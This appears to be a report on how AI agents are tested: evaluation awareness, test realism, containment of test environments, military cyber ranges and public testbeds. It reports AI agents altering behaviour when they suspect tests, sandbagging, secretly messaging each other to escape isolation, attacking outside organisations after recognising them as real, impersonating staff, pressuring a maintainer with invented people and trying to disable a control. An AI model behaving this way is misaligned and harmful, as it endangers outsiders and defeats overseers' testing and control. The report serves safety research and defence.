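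Researchers can look for signs that a model recognises a test in its internal representations, without relying on what it writes. A model represents ideas as patterns of numbers, and researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from these numbers whether the model is working on a test or a real task. They can also strengthen or weaken the pattern, which is called steering, and see whether the model acts differently. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites steering experiments that changed how often models complied with harmful requests. The size and direction of such effects vary between models, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). Outsiders can use these methods only on models whose internal numbers they can access.

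Anthropic estimates how often awareness of being tested affects what its models do. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal state reviews each record of an automated alignment test, and a judge scores the evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports, from the company's documentation, that the evidence linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice in 43% of the records for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema fairly complains that Anthropic says little about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The 43% could reflect minor changes in wording or a model that misbehaves whenever it thinks it is unobserved.

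### Why this breaks the comparison with ranges

Artefacts like those in the Lincoln Laboratory traffic can make a product's score misleading, but a firewall or a drone doesn't try to satisfy the tester, as an agent might. Human trainees know they are in an exercise, but nobody uses one to find out whether they would steal from the payroll when unsupervised. The firm has a similar question about its agent, because it wants to know whether the agent will wait for the manager's approval when nobody seems to be checking.

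Recognising a test distorts the results less when testers only want to know what an agent can do, as in the attacks on AISI's ranges. Even then, an agent may have a reason to do badly on purpose. OpenAI tested for this by letting o3 learn that a high score would have an undesirable consequence, such as blocking its release. The final version of o3 misbehaved in 10.8% of samples.

A little algebra shows when awareness spoils a result. Let *r* be the share of sessions in which an agent thinks it is in a test, *b* its rate of misbehaviour in those sessions, and *m* its rate in the others. Its overall rate of misbehaviour is *rb* + (1 − *r*)*m*. If nothing else differs between the test and real use, the real rate exceeds the test rate by

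(*r*_test − *r*_real) × (*m* − *b*).

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10% of sessions when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspected a test as often as GPT-5.2 did when asked, it would misbehave in at most 0.11% of test sessions but about 9.5% of real ones. This is a bad case, because models seem to suspect tests much less often when nobody asks. According to the formula, testers can reduce the error by making the test as convincing as real use, or developers can reduce it by training an agent that behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test.

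The effect of awareness on behaviour, *m* − *b*, varies a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat, then added one line telling them it was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, an evaluator who had concluded from Fable 5.1 that awareness hardly matters would have been wrong about Fable 5.2.

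Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which two OpenAI researchers tested whether six models respected warnings. The models respected them less often in the test than in similar real programming work, with gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for an attack. The tests and real cases matched only approximately, so awareness may not explain the whole gap.

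Experiments have produced mixed results on how much an agent's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews one study in which inserting remarks expressing this awareness into the reasoning of open-weight models had little effect, and others in which awareness made models refuse more often or take fewer covert actions. Testers therefore can't apply a standard correction for awareness to an agent's score.

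Testbed operators can run the same month of invoices with and without a line announcing the test, then publish the difference in the agent's behaviour. This takes little extra work and would detect the effect in an agent like Fable 5.2. But an agent that has already recognised the test will behave the same in both versions, so the comparison will wrongly suggest that awareness has no effect.

### Greater realism

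Making a test more realistic seems to make it harder to recognise. Souly and colleagues modified Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents a scenario for another and simulates the user and the computer's responses. They replaced the invented tools with close copies of those in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. On ordinary programming tasks, even the model best at telling these simulations from real use did so only 62% of the time. But the models still recognised the sabotage tests, because an opportunity to sabotage safety research is unusual however realistic the tools are.

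The invoice month has the same problem, because an agent may learn to expect the fraud if every simulated March contains exactly one. But if a real accounts clerk meets such a fraud once every twenty months, a testbed that copied this frequency would have to run an average of twenty simulated months for each fraud an agent faced.

Ahlqvist and colleagues tested whether using more computing power could make tests more realistic. At each step of a Petri test, the model running the test drafted several versions of the next message or tool reply. A copy of the model under test criticised the drafts and, after some revision, picked the one that looked most like real use. The researchers then asked the model under test to compare the whole record with records of real conversations. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would judge the test record more realistic half the time.

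| Model under test | Ordinary test judged more realistic | After the extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The models also remarked less often that they were in a test, although GPT-5.5 had rarely done so before. Misbehaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse when the harmful request was explicit, as in an ordinary test, but often went along when the harm was part of routine work. GPT-5.5's bad scores had come mostly from drastic actions, such as emailing a regulator, which it no longer took in the more realistic tests. For the invoice agent, this is a good reason to put the fraud in an ordinary-looking email.

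The extra drafts used to make the tests more realistic took about as much computing as letting an ordinary test run for 235 turns instead of 30, and the longer tests found more misbehaviour. The realistic tests also tended to drift away from what the researchers meant to test, because a convincing next step is often one in which nothing suspicious happens. Even the best result, 26%, is well short of half. According to Infobae, OpenAI says that each generation of its models is better at recognising tests, so an environment that looks real to one may look artificial to the next. A testbed would have to keep improving its realism to remain equally convincing.

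### Replaying real records

Testers can start from real events instead of inventing a company. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one after a user's message and let a new model write the next reply. They compared misbehaviour in these replies with misbehaviour after each model's release. In their main comparison, GPT-5.2's signs of test awareness in replayed conversations stayed within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

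Replay is harder when the agent uses tools. If a clerk paid an invoice last March but the agent being tested queries it, the records contain no reply to that query, so the testbed has to generate one. Williams and colleagues used an AI model to imitate tool replies in records of OpenAI employees' programming work. At first, another model mistook the imitation for the real record only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model had the original record, the right version of the code, a collection of past replies and read-only access to network services. A public testbed would seldom have all of these.

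Public records can partly replace private ones. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) started with public records of real programming sessions and had an AI model continue them towards a temptation, such as a colleague's password in a nearby file. A judge chose these tests as the more realistic record 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the untouched sessions and 29% for scenarios built from scratch. Only five of 900 tests produced even an uncertain remark about being in a test. But the comparison of realism used only ten of the original sessions, and each test added at most three exchanges, whereas a month of invoices would give the agent many more chances to notice something wrong.

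The strongest objection to replay is that few outsiders have enough data for it and that it can miss rare events. OpenAI had about 1.3 million conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of older conversations, their typical error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Replaying old conversations also can't show what an agent will do with a power that no earlier agent had, such as permission to make payments. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a million replays.

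### Testing in real deployments

The most realistic way to test the agent is on the real job. The firm could give the agent a tenth of its actual invoices, have a manager approve every payment, and compare the agent's decisions with a clerk's. The suppliers and old emails would be real, so the agent would have little reason to suspect a test, although it might notice the approvals and behave well because of them.

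Limited deployment can reveal failures that simulation misses, but those failures then happen in real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, they saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and improved its monitoring before restoring limited use.

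Real deployments also lack much of the control that ranges were built to provide. The firm can't rerun March with another agent, and it can't let a payment reach a real fraudster to see whether the agent would send it. If frauds are rare, a small trial may not include any. The firm's suppliers and staff haven't agreed to have their emails published, so outsiders would have to trust its account of the results, much as they do with a secret military test.

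## How well do test environments contain what runs in them?

In 2026, tests by AI developers, their contractors and the UK's AISI put at risk outsiders who hadn't agreed to take part. Agents broke into the systems of several organisations, and one tried to trick the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. Most of these tests should have taken place in closed environments. Military cyber ranges have had to contain dangerous programs for much longer than AI testers have, so their methods are an obvious place to look for a remedy.

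### How military ranges keep a test inside

A military range has to stop malicious programs from getting out and secret data from leaking, whether to the outside world or to another customer's test. It does this partly by separating networks. Physically separated networks share no cables or machines, so a worm in one has no path to the other, but this takes spare equipment and sometimes a technician in the building. Logically separated networks share equipment, and software keeps their traffic apart. Logical separation is cheaper and staff can change it in minutes, but a wrong setting can remove it just as quickly.

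Accreditation guards against mistakes by the people who build and run the range, because an official must approve the design and any later changes before anyone uses the range for secret work. The process is slow. After its 2016 upgrade, the National Cyber Range did not receive its new authorisation until February 2017.

When an event involves several sites, controlled connections block outsiders and contain test traffic. The draft of the U.S. Army's *Performance Work Statement for National Cyber Range Complex* (2017) lists two approved networks for this, the JMETC Multiple Independent Levels of Security Network and the Joint Information Operations Range. A participant therefore needs access to one of them and can't just log in from home. Connecting sites also increases the possible damage, since a program that escapes containment at one site may be able to reach the others.

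Some secure networks use data diodes, which are devices that carry data in one direction only, for example through an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A secret network can take in software updates this way without being able to send anything back. But the sender gets no confirmation that a file arrived intact, and ordinary web browsing doesn't work because it depends on replies. A diode pointing inward also doesn't stop malicious files from coming in. It isn't clear whether the National Cyber Range uses data diodes.

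A data diode, which lets data flow in only one direction, would be a poor fit for most tests of AI agents. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the range has to send it the results of each command and receive its next command, which requires a two-way link. Testers could remove the link by installing the model inside the range, but the developer would then have to trust the range with a valuable product.

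Sanitisation is meant to keep leftovers from one event, such as malicious code or secret files, out of the next. Tamburello says sanitisation restores every exposed system, not only those that staff know were attacked. It takes time between events. It also destroys evidence, so staff have to first save any records they need for an investigation.

### Tests that reached real systems

The fullest first-hand accounts of the 2026 incidents are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and AISI's *Incident Report*. Less is public about the Meta and Google cases. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) covers Meta's, and Willison (2026) discusses Google's on his blog. Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers, was responsible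 for the environments in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases.

| Test | Intended boundary | Error | Outcome | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | No internet, and no contact between agents | Unknown flaws in a shared service | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face and of OpenAI's research systems | Stricter isolation, compulsory monitoring, a pause in some training |
| Anthropic with Irregular, from April | No internet | Misconfiguration | Agents entered the systems of three organisations | More monitoring, and stricter checks on contractors |
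| Meta with Irregular | No internet | Misconfiguration | An agent entered another company's systems and changed part of them | Irregular is writing guidance on secure testing |
| Google with Irregular, May | Presumably no internet | Presumably misconfiguration | Agents entered the systems of three companies | Google plans to harden its sandboxes |
| AISI, July | Open internet, but no access to AISI's other systems | Deliberate internet access with too few limits | 19 unsanctioned actions, with no known harm | Finer network controls, live monitoring, internet access only with a reason |

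OpenAI's case is the only one of these in which agents clearly broke through a barrier. The company had cut the agents off from the internet and, in most tests, from one another. But it let them install software through an internal service that could reach the internet. Agents exploited flaws in that service to leave each other messages and get online, then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

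OpenAI had a chance to stop this earlier. One of its teams saw some of the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. When the service broke down in early July, security staff rebuilt it and wiped the messages, but the leaders handling the outage didn't know what the agents had been using it for. By 8 July the agents had found another way to leave messages. The alert that led to an investigation came on 19 July, eight days after the agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Military-style sanitisation would have wiped the messages too, but it would also have failed, because wiping a machine doesn't fix the flaw that lets agents misuse it.

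*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, concentrated on one week of July, and didn't examine the company's planned fixes.

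The evidence that those fixes work therefore comes from OpenAI. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which searches the models' written reasoning for misbehaviour, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is plausible, but an incident that has already been studied is easier to catch than a new one. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for evaluations and reinforcement-learning training in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If responders can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they have to pause the activity.

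### An open connection that nobody knew about

Anthropic's agents could reach the internet without breaking out of their test environment. Claude's prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left a connection open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude got into real systems. In four of them, an invented target company shared its name with a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program that ran on 15 real computers in about an hour. In the sixth, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped after identifying the system as real.

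For the most part, Claude mistook the real world for part of a test. A realistic range makes this mistake easier to make, because its servers look much like real ones outside. But the mistake doesn't explain all of Claude's behaviour, since Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and it kept attacking.

Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed offline if the prompt had listed the systems it could attack. Writing such a list takes almost no effort, so testers should supply one. But they can't rely on it to contain agents, because some of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and then did it anyway.

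Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a testbed with 10,000 runs a year would have about a 35% chance of at least one break-in each year, or about 19% if the four runs against the same organisation count as one. These are rough estimates because the rate depends heavily on the models, the tasks and how many environments have an open connection. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its disclosure hadn't noticed the intrusions, so testers can't count on victims to report them.

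Irregular said Meta's case came from the same fault as Anthropic's and that no security issues remained open, according to The National CIO Review's *Meta AI Model Hacks External System During Security Test*. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* also links Irregular to an incident with OpenAI's models, separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Including Google's case, models from four developers have reached real systems from Irregular's environments. Sharing a contractor saves developers the work of building their own ranges, but one wrong setting can then affect all of them.

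Irregular stressed in a statement that this was not a sandbox escape, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). That seems accurate but is not very reassuring, because escaping a sandbox takes a capable agent, while a much weaker one can use an open connection. Anthropic says its models used only basic techniques once they were online.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its reviewers found the first suspicious records. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public incident database, adds that the company paused AI training and made organisational changes. Google is less specific in Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*, listing stronger sandboxes among four areas to improve before it gives everyone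 access to its newest model.

### When the testers left the internet on

AISI deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools and show what a capable attacker might do. It also had the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. It ran one challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions, both in one run, and Mythos 5 took the other 17. Mythos 5 therefore appears to account for the remaining nine runs, about a fifth of its 43.

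In the worst case, the agent invented several people to pressure a software maintainer, who refused the malicious code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. AISI's staff shut everything down within an hour of discovering the problem, but by then the activity had been going on for about three days.

The task itself partly caused the misbehavior, because in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to think it couldn't succeed without breaking the rules. OpenAI's agents were in a similar position, since 93% of the tasks they discussed in their messages were among the 198, out of 898, that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Checking that a task has a legitimate solution therefore makes testing safer as well as scoring fairer. This check wouldn't prevent all misbehavior, since some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they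 had the instructions they needed. It also conflicts with the design of Zero Energy, which has no planned route to the goal, so AISI was probably wise to run that range offline.

Internet access also prevents testers from fully sanitising a test environment on their own. One of AISI's agents left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them. Testers can wipe their own machines, but they need GitHub's help to remove what agents leave on its site. AISI got that help only after the incident.

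A later finding suggests that monitors need the power to cut a connection. Anthropic's review of the case, published on 23 October, concluded that it was "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began" (quoted in Associated Press, *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety*, 2026). Telling the model it was dealing with real developers didn't reliably stop it. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to behave this way.

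### A sealed copy, a filtered connection or a live one

Agents do much of their work through the live internet. The invoice agent needs the bank's website and the suppliers' emails, and a programming agent needs to download software and read instructions. To build a sealed copy, testers have to reproduce all of this and keep it up to date, and an agent may fail because they left out something it needed. A filtered connection lets the agent reach only approved sites or services. On a monitored live connection, it can go almost anywhere while people or programs watch and intervene.

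Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, ended up trying all of these in October and November. It told about 40 agents based on Google's Gemini 4 Argon to find the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and never to give up. The agents searched the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the real problems. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that in three hours they sent 36,411 requests, and 487 messages through a channel that Epoch AI had opened for them. Some messages impersonated Epoch AI staff.

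The researchers moved the agents to a local copy of the website but left them connected to the internet, and several kept trying to reach the original. A filter on direct connections blocked most routes, but one agent still got information from the real site through an outside service. The researchers then cut the agents off from the internet completely. Some agents tried to disable a fake control that appeared to be blocking their access, but no outsider was exposed. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* says the company suspended all such tests on 2 November, and that Epoch AI hasn't independently confirmed which models were involved.

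This was a series of improvised fixes rather than an experiment, and neither account gives the share of agents that misbehaved at each stage. Still, the episode shows why adding a copy of a website isn't enough if agents can still reach the original. Trajectory Labs admitted that it should have asked Epoch AI's permission and used more safeguards. It now recommends strict isolation even for tests unrelated to security.

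That recommendation may go too far for ordinary office work, but sorting tests by subject would be a mistake. Looking up answers to mathematics problems sounds harmless, and so does the job Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 4.5 in July, which was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to the Associated Press, the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, where the police system marked it as spam. The agent needed a live web form to do this but no hacking skill.

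A filter is a compromise, and its strength depends on everything it allows through. OpenAI's agents had, in effect, a filtered connection with one approved service. A tester who approves a search engine, a code library and an email provider has to consider what an agent could do with each one and with all of them together. The safest approved services are probably read-only copies that testers make in advance, and with enough of those, the filtered connection becomes a sealed copy. Such copies need storage and upkeep, but AISI's main practical reason for giving agents internet access was to let them download tools, which testers could often have installed beforehand.

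Monitoring that relies on human review can be too slow. Trajectory Labs' agents sent about 200 requests a minute, so they could send about 6,000 more during the 30 minutes that OpenAI gives its staff to assess a severe alert. Human review is useful for deciding whether to restart a test, but only an automatic block can be fast enough to protect outsiders. OpenAI says it is working towards automatic shutdowns for severe cases. These will sometimes stop a harmless run, and testers will then have to decide whether to repeat it or count it as a failure.

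A live connection is easiest to defend when everyone the agent can affect has agreed to the test and can undo its actions. The firm's trial with a tenth of its invoices could meet that standard if a manager approves each payment and the suppliers know about the trial. A test that lets an agent roam the web can't meet it, because the testers can't get consent from everyone the agent might affect. For agents with serious hacking skills, the evidence from 2026 favours a sealed copy, even though it is less realistic. A shopping or office agent is also best tested first in a sealed copy, and then in a small supervised trial to find what the copy left out.

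### Would a military range have prevented this?

Cyber range practices would probably have kept the agents in the misconfigured tests off the public internet. The National Cyber Range verifies each network against its specification before an event, and the U.S. Army wanted contractors to document both the planned and actual configurations. Someone comparing the two should notice an internet connection that nobody had requested. Sites on the range also connect through approved military networks rather than the public internet, so even a wrong setting would probably have left the agents on a government network.

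This isn't certain, because military testers make mistakes as well. At an older range in Texas, people forgot several times to clean contaminated equipment. Even the expert reviewers of Zero Energy missed a wrong router setting, although by then everyone had learned from the summer's incidents to look for such things.

AISI is part of the British government, so its case shows that government ownership isn't enough to prevent these failures. The agents had internet access because AISI's staff had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and didn't reconsider soon enough. A range that required outside approval might have refused the connection, or at least made someone justify it again for a new model. Refusing it would have prevented the incident, but would also have ruled out the test as AISI designed it.

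Physical separation would have made it much harder for the agents that attacked Hugging Face to reach the internet, because a software flaw can't connect networks that have no physical link. But OpenAI's weak point was a service that all its sandboxes shared, and ranges also share the tools that build, monitor and clean their networks. An agent that took over one of those tools might reach another customer's test, which could be worse than a break-in at a website if the range held Top Secret data.

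Designers of military ranges planned for hostile software. The engineers of the losing prototype for the National Cyber Range, for example, assumed that malicious code would take over the test machines, and their precautions would also help against agents. But they had in mind malware, which mostly does what its author planned, and people, who get tired and can lose their clearances. They were not planning for hundreds of agents that search for flaws for days and share what they find.

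There is no public record of how well military ranges contain such agents. The lack of reported escapes proves little, because the military might keep an escape secret and may have run few tests with these agents. A test would be fairly simple in principle. Testers could put capable agents on an otherwise empty range, place a harmless target just outside it, and let the agents try to reach it. OpenAI says it is investing in something similar, continuously using its own models to run simulated attacks on its isolation.

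Even if military methods work, their slowness is an obstacle. An AI developer may change a model or its test environment every week, so a review that takes months would be out of date before it ended. A testbed could reduce the delay by getting approval for an environment once and running thousands of tests in it. Any change to the network, the approved services or the agents' capability would then require a new check. AISI's experience suggests that changes in capability are the easiest to forget, because a more capable model can make an old environment unsafe without anyone changing a setting.

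## What public testbeds for AI agents exist or are planned?

As of December 2026, no government seems to run a large testbed where any developer or researcher can test an AI agent in a realistic office or company network. Governments have paid for parts of one, such as a neutral testing service at NIST and free British software for running agents in sandboxes. Many official plans use the words "testbed" or "sandbox", but most of these plans are for something else.

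### What the United States has promised

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House asks the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF) to invest in testbeds "for piloting AI systems in secure, real-world settings" (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Researchers would use them to develop products for fields such as agriculture, transport and health care. A farm for testing crop-spraying robots would fit that description, but it wouldn't help a firm decide whether to trust an agent with its bank account.

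The plan also recommends regulatory sandboxes, which are legal arrangements rather than isolated computers. Regulators would help companies and researchers try out AI tools quickly, and these users would commit to sharing their data and results. Operators of a public testbed for agents could ask for the same commitment in return for free use.

The plan's closest thing to a cyber range is a "Virtual Proving Ground" for AI and autonomous systems at the Pentagon. The Pentagon is supposed to start by working out what the facility would need, and there is no clear public evidence that it has gone further.

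The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked all 103 of the plan's recommendations in August 2026. It counted seven as complete, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress, but couldn't verify the other 33. The NSF had funded testbeds in agriculture, transport, disaster response and wireless systems. It had also announced a $400 million network of laboratories that scientists can program remotely, but these are for scientific experiments, not for testing agents.

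ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026) describes a free package of Energy Department guidance for scientists who use AI coding tools, including advice on evaluating and monitoring agents. The package isn't a testbed, so a laboratory could use it to plan a test but would still have to build the environment.

S. 3952, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would create a programme across several agencies to support AI testbeds. It also includes a joint testbed for NIST and the Energy Department, but that one is for discovering new materials. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

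### NIST's testing service

The closest American project to a public testbed is NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which began in July 2026. Some participants supply a private dataset and a task, and others supply a model (NIST, 2026). NIST runs the model on the data inside an isolated environment and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. Anyone who accepts the rules can participate, and NIST tests models in the order they arrive.

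These rules would work well for an agent testbed, but AITE doesn't test agents yet. According to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026), AITE starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. These tasks don't need an environment that responds to the model's actions.

AITE is also small so far. It opened with three tests and results from one model, and its first phase will add a "very limited number" of each. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests and full automation, but it has set no dates and says the pace will depend on capacity and interest.

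A separate centre within NIST works on agents. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CAISI has worked on tests of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page so that an agent will follow them. It has also published evaluations of several Chinese models and started an initiative on standards for agents. But developers work with it through agreements with the government, and it doesn't offer a facility that outsiders can book.

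CAISI would need far more money and stability to run a large public testbed. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of AISI, its British counterpart. CAISI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

Tests of the most dangerous abilities are moving to the intelligence agencies. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing how well advanced models can hack. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, has a key role. Its deputy director wouldn't say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). This arrangement may well produce better hacking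 tests than a public body could, but researchers outside government can't use the tests or check the results.

### Military sandboxes and the National Cyber Range Complex

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress established a task force on AI sandbox environments (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534 ("Digital sandbox environments for artificial intelligence")*, 2025). The task force had to exist by 1 April 2026 and will end on 1 January 2030, and the section gives it no budget of its own. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* says the act "establishes" the sandbox environments themselves, but the law establishes only the task force.

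The task force must list the Pentagon's existing sandboxes, work out what users need and match the two. It should also speed up security approvals for parts that many sandboxes share. A new sandbox built from approved parts might then need only a short review.

These sandboxes are for Pentagon staff, from beginners to experts. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, praise Congress for giving staff somewhere to try AI and fail safely, but note that the law includes little detail on how a successful experiment would move from a sandbox into real use. An agent testbed would face the same question, because a firm needs to know what score is good enough before it gives an agent real work.

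Another section of the act gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to write a standard method for assessing its AI models and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Developers release new models several times a year, so the first assessments may cover models that the Pentagon is about to replace.

The National Cyber Range Complex plans to bring "trusted artificial intelligence systems" into its testing, according to HigherGov. This could mean using AI to run tests, testing AI products, or both. The budget summary lists no separate amount for the work. Becoming a public testbed for agents would be a much larger change, because the complex would have to admit people it was built to exclude.

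The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* reports that an Army task force trains agents for jobs such as network analysis and has them carry out operations in a sandbox. Staff treat each agent like a new human operator and plan to loosen its restrictions in steps. The commander said none had strayed so far, but he didn't give enough detail for an outsider to judge how hard the test was.

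Funding for new military facilities is uncertain. Lawmakers were still negotiating the defence act for fiscal 2027 on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) warns of a growing risk that Congress will fund the Pentagon through a year-long stopgap. A stopgap normally keeps spending near the previous year's level and blocks new programmes, so it could delay both the range complex's growth and a virtual proving ground.

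### Britain and the European Union

AISI has released Inspect, free software that anyone can use to write and run tests of AI models. A tester supplies the tasks, tools and scoring method. Inspect acts as the harness and runs the agent's commands inside a sandbox. For a small test, the sandbox can be a container, a lightweight isolated space that shares its host's operating system. Add-ons let testers spread many containers over a cluster of computers or use virtual machines, which isolate the agent from the host more strongly.

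Inspect makes it much easier to repeat a test hundreds of times, but it doesn't include AISI's own ranges or come with a realistic company network to test in. A university group that wanted to reproduce the attack on The Last Ones would have the software to run it but not the network.

The European Union's Testing and Experimentation Facilities are much better funded. Four of them, for health care, farming, manufacturing and cities, started in 2023 with more than €220 million over five years from the EU and its member states. Groups of universities, research institutes and companies run them. Their main users are companies that want to try nearly finished products in places such as hospitals and farms. An agent that schedules hospital appointments might be suitable for testing there, but the facilities are not designed to run the same agent through thousands of identical copies of an office.

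| Project | Owner | Status in December 2026 | Public budget | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Technology Evaluation | NIST | Running, without agents so far | – | Anyone who supplies a model or dataset |
| CAISI's evaluations | NIST | Running, but no longer publishing | $10 million a year | Government, with developers by agreement |
| Classified hacking tests | US security agencies | Framework complete | – | Developers who volunteer |
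| AI sandbox task force | Pentagon | Required by law | None in the law | Pentagon staff |
| Virtual proving ground | Pentagon | Recommended | – | Not settled |
| NSF testbeds | NSF and its grant holders | Funded | No single total | Mainly researchers in particular fields |
| Inspect | UK AISI | Published | Free to users | Anyone |
| Testing and Experimentation Facilities | European research groups and companies | Running | Over €220 million in five years | Mainly companies |

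### Has anyone proposed cyber ranges as the model?

People have argued for AI testbeds and for using AI on cyber ranges, but a detailed public argument for copying the National Cyber Range is hard to find. *Creating an AI Testbed for Government* (Huang, 2022) proposed a testbed for AI models that the US government buys to serve citizens. Huang argued that the government had no uniform way to check that such models were secure and robust, but acknowledged that a standard test for every model and use would be extremely hard to create. Agents have made this harder, because the same agent may pay invoices in one office and answer complaints in another.

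The speakers quoted by Route Fifty support ranges mainly as places to train people. Dan Waddell of IBM suggested running executives through AI scenarios, training technical staff separately against attacks that use AI, and then combining the two groups. He thinks this would help customers trust AI. It might, but an exercise can make people more confident without showing them whether an agent is reliable. Simon Vernon of the SANS Institute, a training company, complained that ranges often feel "static", which would be a serious fault in a testbed for agents that keep improving.

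AgentCyberRange, the proposal closest to an open range, argues that a lack of reproducible ranges has held back tests of AI attacks. That argument supports publishing environments more than building a staffed facility.

### Three ways to build one

A government could build a central facility whose staff design and run the tests, as the National Cyber Range does. It could run a shared platform where users start their own tests, as researchers do on SPHERE. Or it could publish complete environments for people to run on their own computers, using software like Inspect.

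| | Central staffed facility | Shared self-service platform | Published environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of test content | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Repeatability | Good inside, hard for outsiders to check | Good | Good if users follow the same set-up |
| Cost of renewal to the owner | High | High at first, then lower per user | Low, but someone must still do the work |
| Access for small research groups | Poor without reserved places | Good with quotas | Good for those who can pay for computing |

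Secrecy matters because agents can look up answers. CAISI searched records of its old tests and found that some models had used the internet to find published solutions to hacking challenges. Blocking internet access prevents this during a test, but a developer may already have trained the model on the solution. An executive at Scale AI told FedScoop that governments need tests whose contents models have never seen. He is probably right, though his company sells such tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale built with CAISI.

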